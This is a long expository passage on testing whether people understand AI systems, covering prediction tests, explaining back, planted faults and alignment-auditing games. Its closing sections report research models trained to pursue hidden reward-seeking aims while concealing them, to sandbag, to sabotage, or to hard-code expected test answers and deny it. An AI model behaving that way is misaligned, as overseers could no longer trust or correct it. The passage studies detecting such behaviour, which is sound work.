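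A better reply is that predicting is only one of the six clusters, and Speith and colleagues say it doesn't require causal knowledge. The clerk can't explain why the employee's score was too low. If the lender considers taking off two points for a missed payment instead of four, the clerk has no memory of such a case to draw on, but anyone who knows the formula can work out the effect. The clerk also fails Grimm's test of anticipating how a change in one part affects the rest, as long as the parts include the system's workings as well as its inputs.

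Páez would say that the clerk has given up on explaining the system and has come to "trust it as one trusts a reliable oracle". He worries that patterns in past data may not hold in future, and that people who know only the inputs and outputs can't tell when the patterns will stop holding. If a programmer corrects the years for self-employed applicants, many of the clerk's memories will be out of date, and the clerk won't know which.

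Nobody could memorise a language model's answers to every input, because it accepts too many. Someone who reliably predicts its answers to new questions must have noticed some regularity, even if only a superficial one. Memorisation is a greater problem in tests of small systems, and in any test that reuses examples people have already studied.

### An engineer who cannot do the sum

The second case is the reverse. An engineer knows how a neural network works but can't predict its output, because that would take billions of calculations. It seems unfair to say the engineer doesn't understand the network just because nobody can do that much arithmetic.

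De Regt and Dieks's proposal avoids this result because it requires people to recognise typical consequences without exact calculation. An officer who is bad at arithmetic but knows that another missed payment would lower the score and a longer career would raise it understands the formula well enough. Hills's condition about suitable circumstances also helps, because these can reasonably include having a calculator or computer.

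But suppose that the engineer can't say even roughly how changing the input would change the output. Fleisher describes the developers of neural networks as being in much this position. They know how each unit works, how the units connect and how the training adjusted them, yet in some sense they don't know why the system does what it does. The ability view seems to give the right answer here, which is that these developers understand and could explain the components and the training, but do not understand the system's behaviour.

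A more basic objection is that abilities result from understanding rather than constitute it. The philosopher Maya Krishnan has made a similar point about interpretability, and a person could understand a system but be unable to speak or operate the controls. Speith and colleagues largely concede the point. They say they are offering a useful way to specify understanding, not a definition of its nature, and that measured abilities may be fallible signs of it. They add that in many settings people need the abilities anyway. For example, an overseer needs to be able to act when a system fails, as well as understand it.

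Krishnan would go further and stop talking about understanding altogether. If the aim is a fair system, she argues, researchers should work on fairness directly. Speith and colleagues answer that the same few abilities serve many aims, so they are worth studying in their own right. Besides, even if a system meets every technical requirement for fairness, April and Sam still need a way to know that it does.

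Queloz and Beckmann, who mainly ask whether AI models themselves understand anything, observe that in people one competence is a largely reliable sign of others. Someone who explains a subject well can usually predict and diagnose problems in it too. The clerk and the officer are exceptions, so a tester who checked only prediction or only explanation would miss what one of them lacks.

### From statements to observations

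Speith and colleagues rule out self-reports as measures of understanding, so DARPA's six statements need other evidence to support them. The table below pairs each statement with an ability and something another person could observe, using the invented lender as the example. The applications in these tests should be new to the officer, to guard against memorising, and should come with the applicants' true work histories. The last row adds the ability to correct an error.

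| Statement | Ability | Observation that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| I understand why | Explaining an output and applying the explanation to similar cases | The officer says what kept the employee's score below 20, then does the same for an unfamiliar refusal |
| I understand why not | Explaining an output against a stated alternative | Told that a colleague with the same income and missed payment got the loan, the officer names the colleague's extra year in the job |
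| I know when you succeed | Predicting where the system will be right | Before seeing any decisions, the officer picks out a large group of applications, and the system decides nearly all of them correctly |
| I know when you'll fail | Predicting where the system will be wrong | Before seeing any decisions, the officer names the group to recheck, and it contains most of the errors and few correct decisions |
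| I know when to trust you | Assessing single outputs and acting on the judgement | The officer upholds the employee's 19 and overturns the self-employed applicant's 19 |
| I know why you erred | Explaining an error by its cause | The officer traces the wrong refusal to the recorded zero and says which other applicants it affects |
| I can correct the error (not on DARPA's list) | Intervening | After the officer's correction, self-employed applicants get the right scores and nobody else's score changes |

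## Testing understanding by asking people to predict the system

Suppose the loan officer at the invented lender says "I understand why" about the employee who scored 19. A tester could check this by asking what the lender would have decided if the employee had earned 46 instead of 44. (It would have approved the loan, because the score would have been 20.) If the officer gets many questions like this right, about applications nobody has discussed, that is much better evidence of understanding than the officer's statement. This is a *prediction test*, and it measures what researchers call *simulatability*, which is how well people can predict what a system will do.

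### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim described two versions of the test in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). In *forward simulation*, people see an input and an explanation and predict the system's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, they also see the output, and say what would have to change for the system to give a different one.

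Forward simulation is too easy if the explanation concerns the same input. "22 − 4 + 1 = 19" doesn't leave the officer much to predict. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore explained some inputs and tested people on others. Their forward test had four steps:

1. People studied 16 examples, each with the true answer and the model's output but no explanation.
2. Without looking back at the examples, they predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
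3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the model's output for the same new inputs again.

Hase and Bansal also changed the counterfactual test, because it is hard to run on a large scale if people have to invent the edits to the input themselves. In their version, people saw an input, its true answer, the model's output, and an edited copy of the input. They predicted what the model would do with the edited copy, then predicted again after seeing an explanation of the original output.

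At the lender, the officer might learn that the system refused the self-employed applicant, who had an income of 38 and ten years of work. The officer would then have to predict what the system would do if the applicant had worked for fifteen years. An officer who knows only the formula will calculate a score of 34 and predict approval. But the software would still record zero years, so the score would stay at 19 and the system would refuse the applicant again. An explanation showing 19 points for income and 0 for years in the job could lead the officer to predict this.

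### Measuring the gain

People can often predict a good deal without any explanation, so the number that matters is the improvement:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The same gain is harder to achieve for someone who already makes few mistakes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore divides the gain by the largest improvement that was possible:

normalised gain = gain ÷ (1 − accuracy without the explanation)

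If an explanation raises a person's accuracy at predicting the system from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 percentage points. Their error rate falls from 30% to 20%, so the explanation has removed a third of the errors and the normalised gain is 33%. A rise from 90% to 95% is only 5 points but removes half the errors. A normalised gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative one means the explanation misled people.

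The normalised figure becomes unstable when people start out nearly perfect. Someone who improves from 97 right answers out of 100 to 98 has also removed a third of their errors, but the whole effect comes from one answer.

Some of the gain may also come from practice. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, people saw the examples twice and answered the same questions twice, which might help a little even without explanations. Researchers could measure the effect of practice by having a second group repeat everything without explanations.

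### Why the system's mistakes need so much space

Doshi-Velez and Kim specify that people must predict the system's output "regardless of the true output". If the system is usually right, though, a person can predict its output well without knowing anything about the system. The loan model, for example, decides 920 of 1,000 applications correctly. An experienced officer could ignore the model, work out the correct decision every time, and predict the model's decisions with 92% accuracy. The test would then measure the officer's knowledge of lending.

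Hase and Bansal prevented this by using equal numbers of inputs that the model got right and wrong. The officer who always gives the correct decision scores 50% on such a test. They also chose the edited inputs so that half of them left the model's output unchanged. Repeating the original output therefore scores 50% too.

A person's score on a balanced test, which has equal numbers of right and wrong decisions by the model, can differ from how well they predict the system in everyday work. Suppose an officer correctly predicts 90% of the model's right decisions and 50% of its wrong ones. The officer's balanced score is 70%, but in ordinary use, where 92% of the model's decisions are right, the officer would predict about 87% of them. The balanced score better reflects how well the officer knows what the model does when it goes wrong, which is the knowledge that matters for oversight.

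Hase and Bansal also required people to predict the system's output for every input. If people could skip questions, an explanation that applied to only a few cases might look better than it was. This rule matters a great deal when language models make the predictions.

### Early results with students

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One neural network judged whether a film review was positive, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each student received one of five kinds of explanation, including LIME's feature weights, rules, and comparisons with similar known cases ("prototypes").

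Only two results were clearly positive. LIME improved predictions on the income data by about 11 percentage points, from about 71%. Prototypes improved counterfactual predictions by about 10 points, from about 63%. A combination of four methods produced no clear gain. Most of the estimates had a margin of error of around 10 points, so some of the other methods may have helped too. But the two positive results are tentative, because the researchers made 20 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold chance alone would produce one false positive on average.

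The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. On the film reviews, the difference in accuracy between an explanation rated 5 and one rated 4 was somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. This doesn't rule out a modest connection, but it makes ratings a poor substitute for testing people's predictions.

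One of their failures suggests why an accurate explanation may not help. The network had judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive, and a rule-based explanation gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for this. The students had to predict whether the judgement would change if "bittersweet" were replaced with "teary". The rule covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so they couldn't use it to predict the result. Similarly, someone who knows that the lender approves everyone with an income of 40 or more and no missed payments can't tell from this whether it would approve an applicant with an income of 39.

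### Predicting a mistake without noticing it

People who can predict a system well don't necessarily use it well. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested both skills in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and predictions, but the model was presented as using either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people saw either the weight of each feature or only the final prediction.

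The two-feature model with visible weights was the easiest to predict. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, so people could roughly work out its predictions in their heads. But showing the weights didn't help in itself, because people who saw all eight weights made the worst predictions of any group, including those who saw none.

The first experiment ended with an apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model didn't account for this combination and predicted far too high a price. People who could see the model's weights gave estimates closer to that price than people who couldn't, so they were worse at correcting the mistake. The second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

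In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, but a message pointing out the unusual layout largely removed it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights gave people so much to read that they overlooked the apartment. In the first two experiments, people may also have stuck too closely to the high price they had just predicted the model would give.

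People who couldn't see the weights seem to have assumed that the model would account for the strange layout, so they expected a lower price than it gave. A prediction test would count this as an error. Yet these people judged the apartment's value better, partly because they expected the model's price to be sensible and did not value the apartment the way the model did. Speith and colleagues separate predicting from assessing, which is useful here because the same fact about bathrooms can help with one and hinder the other.

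Visible weights can still help someone who is looking for failures. The researchers used the large weight on bathrooms to work out which apartments the model would misprice. Their participants, however, had twelve apartments to price and were not told to look for mistakes.

### Predicting from an explanation in words

A language model's explanation of one answer often implies something about its other answers. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested such expectations in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. A language model wrote follow-up questions to an explanation, and people judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one. The researchers then compared the implied answers with the actual answers of the model that gave the explanation.

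They measured two things. *Precision* here means how often the expectations were right, which differs from the precision of a user's claims about a failure region:

precision = questions where the model gives the implied answer ÷ all questions with an implied answer

*Generality* measures how varied those questions are:

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions with an implied answer

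Suppose an explanation leads to ten follow-up questions. It implies an answer to six of them, and the model gives the implied answer to five of those six, so the precision is 5 ÷ 6, or 83%. One of the similarity measures counts the important words that two questions share and divides by the number of different important words across both. "Can penguins fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?" have three different important words and share only "fly", so their similarity is 1/3. The generality score uses similarity to identify narrow explanations, which can be very precise about a handful of nearly identical questions.

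GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no questions. In one case, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich was hard to get in Casablanca because most people in Morocco don't eat pork, but then answered that pork belly was not hard to find there. Chen and colleagues also found that precision was unrelated to plausibility, so training models to give explanations that people like might not make the models more predictable.

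The 80% figure has no baseline, because nobody predicted the answers without the explanations. Some of the follow-up answers may have been easy to guess from the original answer or from common knowledge. Chen and colleagues did test whether the content of the explanation mattered. When they made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

People also disagreed about what an explanation implied. One model's explanation of why monkeys don't outlive humans compared their average lifespans. Some people thought this implied an answer about whether turtles outlive sharks, because the same method would work, while others thought it didn't, because the explanation gave no lifespans for turtles or sharks. The researchers told people to consider what followed logically from the explanation, using common knowledge to fill gaps, but agreement was still only moderate.

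*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends the method to longer outputs, such as summaries, where people can't be expected to predict the exact words. Readers instead use the explanation to form an idea of the possible outputs, and the test is whether the real output contains the information they expected.

### More confident but hardly more accurate

Hong and Roth (2026) added the missing baseline, predictions made without the model's explanation, in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Their 28 student volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a follow-up question. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation. Hong and Roth told them to predict the model's answer even if they thought that answer was wrong, and they had to choose yes or no every time.

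Accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The normalised gain in accuracy was about 5%. There were 100 predictions for each of seven kinds of follow-up question, so the improvement was about 14 more correct answers out of 700. Hong and Roth caution that their study was too small to measure small effects reliably, so the true gain could be zero or several points. The rise in confidence was much larger. Part of it may come from practice, since the explanations always came in the second phase, but practice did little for accuracy.

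| How the follow-up question differed | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It included extra relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| It replaced the key term with a similar or broader one | 76% | 80% |
| It used a stronger or weaker word, such as "some" for "all" | 82% | 84% |
| It changed an assumption behind the question | 36% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 wrote it | 56% | 54% |
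| GPT-4 wrote it | 46% | 47% |
| Llama-3.3 wrote it | 58% | 58% |

The choice of questions affected the accuracy of people's predictions far more than the explanations did. When the follow-up question changed an assumption, people predicted less accurately than chance. One participant noticed that GPT-4's explanation depended on all conditions being right for a dealer to buy a Boeing 737, and didn't indicate what the model would say under the follow-up's changed conditions. Some explanations made predictions worse. After reading that mail carriers' work was less dangerous than certain other jobs, one participant abandoned a correct prediction and decided that the model would call police work dangerous.

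A tester who asked people only how confident they felt would have concluded that the explanations worked very well. But if extra confidence leads an overseer to make fewer checks, an explanation that raises confidence without improving understanding is worse than no explanation.

### When other models do the predicting

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports better results using language models instead of human readers. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, classified short descriptions of people, for example by deciding whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their answers. Five other models then predicted what each of the 18 would decide about another real case that differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure.

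Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the normalised gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, depending on the model that gave the explanations. The gain also varied widely by task. It was 42.8% on predictions of diabetes but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas. For individual models, all five predictors were wrong after between about 6% and 15% of explanations.

Even a perfect explanation would not have produced a normalised gain of 100%, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. The researchers had two models answer every question many times and calculated the best score any predictor could achieve. For Qwen3-32B, the ceiling was 77.8% and the actual gain was 35.6%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

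One possible reason among several that these gains are larger than those of Hong and Roth's volunteers is that the cases are more orderly. An explanation that mentions a patient's age and cholesterol is likely to apply to another patient described by the same features. General-knowledge questions are less regular, and the reader may need facts that the explanation doesn't contain. The paper takes an example from Chen and colleagues in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and compares their weights. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill. A reader who understood the model's reasoning perfectly would still have to guess what weight it would give for a dollar bill.

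The explanations also came from newer models. Most of the 18 models were recent, whereas GPT-4 was about three years old when Hong and Roth published their study. But greater capability is probably not the whole reason. Larger models in the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families tended to give more helpful explanations, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend with size.

The results also depend on the predictor. Hong and Roth gave GPT-4's explanations to two language models as well, and their accuracy rose by about 15 and 31 percentage points on average across all the explanations in the study. These gains aren't directly comparable to the volunteers' 2 points because only the models could decline to guess, and declining counted as a wrong answer. In one set of questions, the weaker model's overall accuracy rose from 36% to 66% with the explanation, mostly because it guessed 77% of the time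 instead of 44%. When it did guess, its accuracy rose only from 81% to 85%.

Most of that gain came from the model guessing more often instead of declining to answer. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its accuracy would have been about 64% without the explanation and 77% with it, a gain of about 14 points instead of 30. This is still larger than the volunteers' gain, although they saw only a selection of the questions.

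Models may get more out of the same text than people do. They don't get tired after many questions, and a fluent explanation may not affect them in the same way. If so, an explanation that improves a model's predictions must contain useful information, but we still wouldn't know whether people can extract it. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about what an explanation implied almost as well as people agreed with each other. In Hong and Roth's study, however, the model's yes-or-no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. An experiment that gave people and models identical questions, with no option to decline, would largely settle whether models get more out of explanations than people do.

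### Information about the model or about the task

A predictor can benefit from an explanation without learning anything specific about the model that wrote it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested this by replacing a model's explanations with ones from models in other families that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements.

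Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar pattern for models that answered questions about a passage of text. Giving the predictor the model's chain of thought raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4 points for a justification written after the answer. But one model's chain of thought also helped predict other models. Llama-3's chain of thought improved predictions of Llama-3 by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models by 18.2 points on average.

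One example suggests how this happens. The model was asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, but the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. The predictor saw this mismatch noted in the chain of thought and correctly expected the model to give no answer. The mismatch is in the passage itself, so noticing it would help predict any careful reader's answer.

A large gain is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge. The difference in gain between a model's own explanation and a substitute is better evidence, and in both studies it is modest. Such explanations may still be useful and faithful, because two models may use the same reasons, in which case a true account of one would also be roughly true of the other.

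### When a stand-in solves the task itself

Researchers often use language models instead of people as predictors because human studies are slow and expensive. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) show how this can go wrong in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They repeated and extended an earlier method in which a language model predicts the outputs of a smaller program that sorts texts, such as one that sorts biographies by whether the subject is a dentist, a physician or a surgeon.

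A capable language model standing in for a person can read the biography and work out the profession itself. In one comparison, researchers gave the model only the task and the category names, with no explanation or examples of the program's decisions. It still predicted more than 70% of those decisions correctly on several sets of texts.

The test was balanced, so the program had misclassified half the texts. A stand-in that always gave the true category would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, it had to match at least 40% of the program's mistakes. Poché and colleagues don't trace the individual matches, but they probably occurred because texts that are hard for one program to classify are also hard for another. Balancing the test therefore makes the shortcut less effective but doesn't eliminate it.

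Explanations added little to these scores. For what the program associated with dentists, one method listed sensible terms such as "teeth" and "dentistry" and another listed "scholarship" and "professor", but the two methods had the same average score. Instructing the stand-in to imitate the program generally made its predictions worse. Explanations helped most when the texts were hard to classify, for instance when the stand-in had to distinguish anger from annoyance.

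This could mean that the explanations contain little useful information, or that the stand-in hardly uses them because it finds the task easy. In the second case, a good explanation would get a poor score. Subtracting the stand-in's accuracy without an explanation doesn't solve this problem, since a stand-in that ignores the explanation will do equally well with and without it.

Hiding the category names stops the stand-in from predicting the program's outputs just by recognising a surgeon, but only if the explanation doesn't reveal the names. If the outputs are labelled Class 0 and Class 1, an explanation can improve predictions just by revealing that Class 0 means surgeons. Poché and colleagues built a deliberately empty explanation that did only this, and it beat every real method. A test of the lender that called its decisions A and B would have the same fault. The words "A means approval"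 would greatly improve predictions without giving any information about income, missed payments or years in the job.

Poché and colleagues recommend five precautions:

- Include even more of the program's mistakes, since these reveal most about how it differs from a good solution of the task.
- Add an explanation that only leaks the category names, and don't credit a method that fails to beat it.
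- Use several language models as stand-ins, prefer the more capable ones, and report each one's results separately.
- Repeat the test often enough for stable results, and report the size of the gain as well as its statistical significance.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that a stand-in can't solve from what it already knows.

Their stand-ins were fairly small models that didn't reason at length before answering. A stronger model might follow the explanation more closely, but it would also be better at solving the task on its own, so the last precaution will become harder to take as models improve.

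### A perfect score for the wrong reason

Hase and Bansal value prediction tests because they think success indicates that a person understands why a model produces its outputs. The invented lender is a counterexample. Suppose a manager tells the officer that self-employed people with no missed payments need an income of at least 40 because their earnings are less steady. The manager made up this reason, but the software records zero years for all of these applicants, so they reach 20 points exactly when their income is 40 or more. The officer can therefore predict which of them will reach 20 points while being wrong about why.

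The officer can now predict every decision about this group, including what would happen if an applicant had a different income or had worked longer. Unlike the clerk who memorised the list of decisions, the officer has learned a short rule that works for new cases, so adding unfamiliar applications to the test won't reveal the problem. The explanation would produce a large gain even though it is unfaithful. It would also hide the defect, because the officer would mistake the wrongful refusals for deliberate policy.

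*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's utility from its faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation has utility if it helps people achieve their goals, so a prediction test directly measures utility for people whose goal is to predict the system. For example, an applicant who knows the rule about an income of 40 can avoid a pointless application, whatever the reason for the rule.

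A pass also shows understanding only of the kinds of input in the test. An officer who is asked only about employees could answer every question correctly and still know nothing about the zeros. A fail can also be misleading. Some of Hase and Bansal's students found it hard to remember what they had learned from the examples, which they could not consult while predicting. Letting people keep their notes, as they would at work, would separate poor memory from poor understanding.

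To catch the officer's false belief, a tester has to ask about a change to the system as well as changes to the application. For example, the tester could ask what will happen to the self-employed applicant with an income of 38 once the software records ten years of work correctly. An officer will predict another refusal if they believe the manager, but the score will be 29 and the lender will approve the loan.

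## Testing understanding by repair, fault-finding and explaining back

The officer who believed the manager's story about unsteady earnings predicted every decision about the self-employed applicants correctly. A tester who also asked "Why do they need an income of 40?" would have heard the false reason. A tester can also plant a fault in a system and see whether people find it, or ask them to repair or rebuild part of the system.

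### Explaining back

Hoffman and colleagues list eleven ways to draw out a person's mental model. One is the prediction test, and four others ask people to give their own account of the system or judge somebody else's. The table applies these four to the invented lender and adds the drawbacks Hoffman and colleagues see in each.

| Method | What the person does | At the invented lender | Drawback |
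|---|---|---|---|
| Teach-back | Explains the system in their own words | The officer tells a new colleague how an application becomes a decision | Transcribing and analysing the answers takes a long time |
| Diagramming | Draws the parts of the system and labels the links between them | The officer draws the form, the software, the formula and the cut-off | Drawing takes time |
| Glitch detection | Looks for errors in an explanation | The officer reads that a missed payment costs two points, and should object | Someone has to build in the errors, and people may explain them away |
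| ShadowBox | Lists the good and bad points of an explanation, then sees an expert's list | The officer criticises the manager's story, then reads a programmer's criticisms | It may bring out only part of what the person thinks |

People explain errors away with what Hoffman and colleagues call *knowledge shields*, arguments that protect a simple but misleading picture. For example, an officer who sees a zero in the file of someone with ten years of work might decide that self-employment doesn't count as a job, and so miss the defect.

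Teach-back also changes what it measures. People tend to overestimate how well they understand complicated systems, and having to explain one corrects this and helps them learn. This makes teach-back useful in training, but a tester who wants to know what the officer understood beforehand should run the prediction test first.

To score an account, a researcher breaks it into concepts, relations between concepts, and propositions (complete statements). In Hoffman and colleagues' example, an expert explains a car's cruise control. A magnet on the drive shaft lets a control unit calculate the car's speed. The unit operates an electric motor linked to the accelerator and keeps adjusting the engine speed until the driver switches it off. Hoffman and colleagues count ten concepts in the expert's wording (such as the car's speed), seven relations (such as "mounted on") and six propositions (such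 as "the magnet is mounted on the drive shaft"). A user's score is the share of these that also appear in their own account.

Suppose a driver says that cruise control measures the car's speed, moves the accelerator, and steers around bends. This account might contain three of the expert's concepts (30%), two of the relations (29%) and two of the propositions (33%). The false claim about steering doesn't lower these scores, because they measure only how complete the account is. A tester should also calculate how much of the account is true, which here is two statements out of three.

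The score also depends on the expert. If the lender's expert is a manager who knows only the formula, an officer who mentions the false zeros will get no credit for it.

Reading what people wrote can reveal more than the score. In the cruise-control example, a participant objects that the device doesn't detect the engine speed. The expert said only that it detects the turning of the drive shaft and *adjusts* the engine speed, so the participant has misread the explanation. Asking for a few predictions about when the car will speed up or slow down might never have revealed this.

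Hoffman and colleagues warn that people who do well on one kind of test may do badly on another. They cite a study in which better diagrams weren't associated with better predictions, and another in which people ran a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even wrong understanding of it. They hypothesize that good performance is a sign of a good mental model, but say that nobody should take this for granted.

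They therefore recommend using more than one method. A later version of their paper, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), describes experiments that did this with a strategy game played by software agents. The researchers paused a replay after every few decisions and asked people to predict an agent's next action. People then described what the agent had done and explained why they had predicted that action or a different one. In one experiment they also described what they took to be errors in the agent's reasoning. Because this takes a lot of work, the paper suggests starting with 10 to 12 people. If those with better mental models also perform better, later studies can measure performance alone.

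### Planting a fault

Explaining back tests understanding only if someone already has a correct account to compare the explanation with, and for most AI systems nobody does. Fault-finding has a similar problem, because an auditor who reports two faults in a real system may have found all of them or only a tenth.

Testers get round this by planting a fault themselves. They alter one copy of a system, leave another alone, and give both to auditors who don't know which is which. The planted fault is the *ground truth*, or known right answer. An auditor can go wrong by missing the fault in the altered copy or by reporting it in the unaltered one, which is a false alarm.

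This method can penalize people for finding faults that the system already had. Suppose a tester alters a copy of the lender's software so that it ignores missed payments more than a year old. An auditor who reports the false zeros instead has found a defect that harms real applicants, but the tester doesn't know about it and will mark the answer wrong.

Researchers first used planted faults to test explanations of fairly small models. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes two designs from the 2016 paper that introduced LIME. In one, researchers showed people explanations from a model with a known bug, then checked whether those people spotted the model's bad reasons and whether they still trusted it. In the other, people chose between two models that performed about equally well, only one of which had the bug.

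*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) compared several kinds of fault. Its 54 participants acted as quality testers for an imaginary company that sold animal-recognition programs. They saw pictures of dogs, the breed a model had assigned to each, and a heat map of the parts of the picture that had supposedly influenced the model's choice. They then rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to recommend the model for sale.

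One faulty model relied on the background of the picture. The heat maps showed this, and most participants noticed that the highlighted areas weren't the ones they expected. Even so, the median ratings for this model were 2 or 3, depending on the type of heat map, against 3 or 4 for a sound model. Participants rejected the other faulty models much more firmly, including one trained on wrongly labelled pictures and one with some of its weights reset. But they did so mainly because they could see that the dog breeds were wrong, and the heat maps had little influence. As Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge, this may not carry over to tasks that people know less about. For example, a wrongly refused loan is harder for a loan officer to recognise than a wrong dog breed is for most people.

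In a second study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for. They planted shortcuts in the training pictures. For example, they pasted a hospital's tag onto every hand X-ray of a child below the age of puberty, so that a model could learn to recognise these children by the tag. They then had 200 people rate models that classified dogs, and warned only half of the participants about possible shortcuts.

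People without the warning gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 with each of three kinds of explanation, and 4 with no explanation. The explanations may have raised some doubt, but 3 is the middle of the scale, not a rejection. Among people with the warning, only those using a method called TCAV rejected the faulty model, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a concept affects a model's output, but the user has to name the concept, so they must already suspect stripes in the background before TCAV can confirm that the stripes affect the output.

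Separate tests found that heat maps also raised false alarms. They often highlighted the hospital tag even when the model ignored it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this. It measures how much information an explanation contains about a shortcut, and finds that there is often a good deal, but in a form that people would often fail to notice. The two results are compatible, because readers can miss the evidence in an explanation that a model is faulty.

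### The 2025 auditing game

A language model can make an auditor's job harder by denying that it has a fault. In early 2025, Anthropic tested whether people could find a fault despite such denials. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, reports the result and calls this kind of test an *auditing game*.

The researchers trained a model to exploit invented flaws in its grader. The model learned from made-up documents that such graders reward chocolate in recipes, film recommendations and reminders to vote, whether or not these suit the question. Further training taught it to put such things in its answers and to conceal why. The model also exploited a few flaws that the researchers had left out of this further training, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from the grader and not just a set of habits. Sheshadri,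 Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, got the same result when they built a public version of the model.

Four teams then investigated the original model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the hidden aim. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to the samples of training data. That is plausible, because the made-up documents explicitly describe the grader's supposed flaws. But the fourth team had neither the data nor the weights, so its failure doesn't show which of the two mattered more. The game also had only one model and four teams, too few to estimate how often auditors would succeed.

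The same people can't play again once they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* uses AI agents instead, since they start each run with no memory of the answer. A single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to stick to an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Success depended on tools for searching the training data and examining the model's internal workings. The researchers had used the same game while developing the agents, so the agents might well have done worse on other models.

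### Decoys and false alarms

All four teams in Anthropic's game knew that something was wrong with the model. Real auditors don't know this in advance, and may suspect a sound model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested for this mistake by including decoys. Auditors received five models and had to say which ones were hiding their abilities. Some of the others had odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

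The auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one that was hiding its abilities and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. When they could also train the models further, they got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would have got two and a half right on average.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result. A person working with an AI agent identified three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and cleared two harmless ones. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Together, the two games suggest that auditors can find open misbehaviour fairly reliably, and that concealed misbehaviour is far harder to find.

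### Benchmarks of models with planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single game with 56 models. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, each in four ways that vary in how hard they make the audit, and then trained the models not to admit to the behaviours. One model is secretly biased towards Russia's interests, another invents references about AI safety, and a third gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally.

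An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right.

| What the agent could use | Share of successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus transcripts from an automatic testing program | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus a version of the model altered to be more honest | 22.3% |
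| Conversation, plus text the model produced outside the chat format, from many automatically written openings | 58.0% |

Two of the extra tools made the agent perform worse. The altered model often reported faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. The transcripts distracted the agent from behaviours it would have found without them.

The agent sometimes missed a behaviour even when it had the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. A tool that reads a model's internal activity picked out patterns related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and coding. In another case, a summary plainly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for flattery.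 Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. People had the same problem with the heat maps, and in both cases the test has to include whoever will use the tool.

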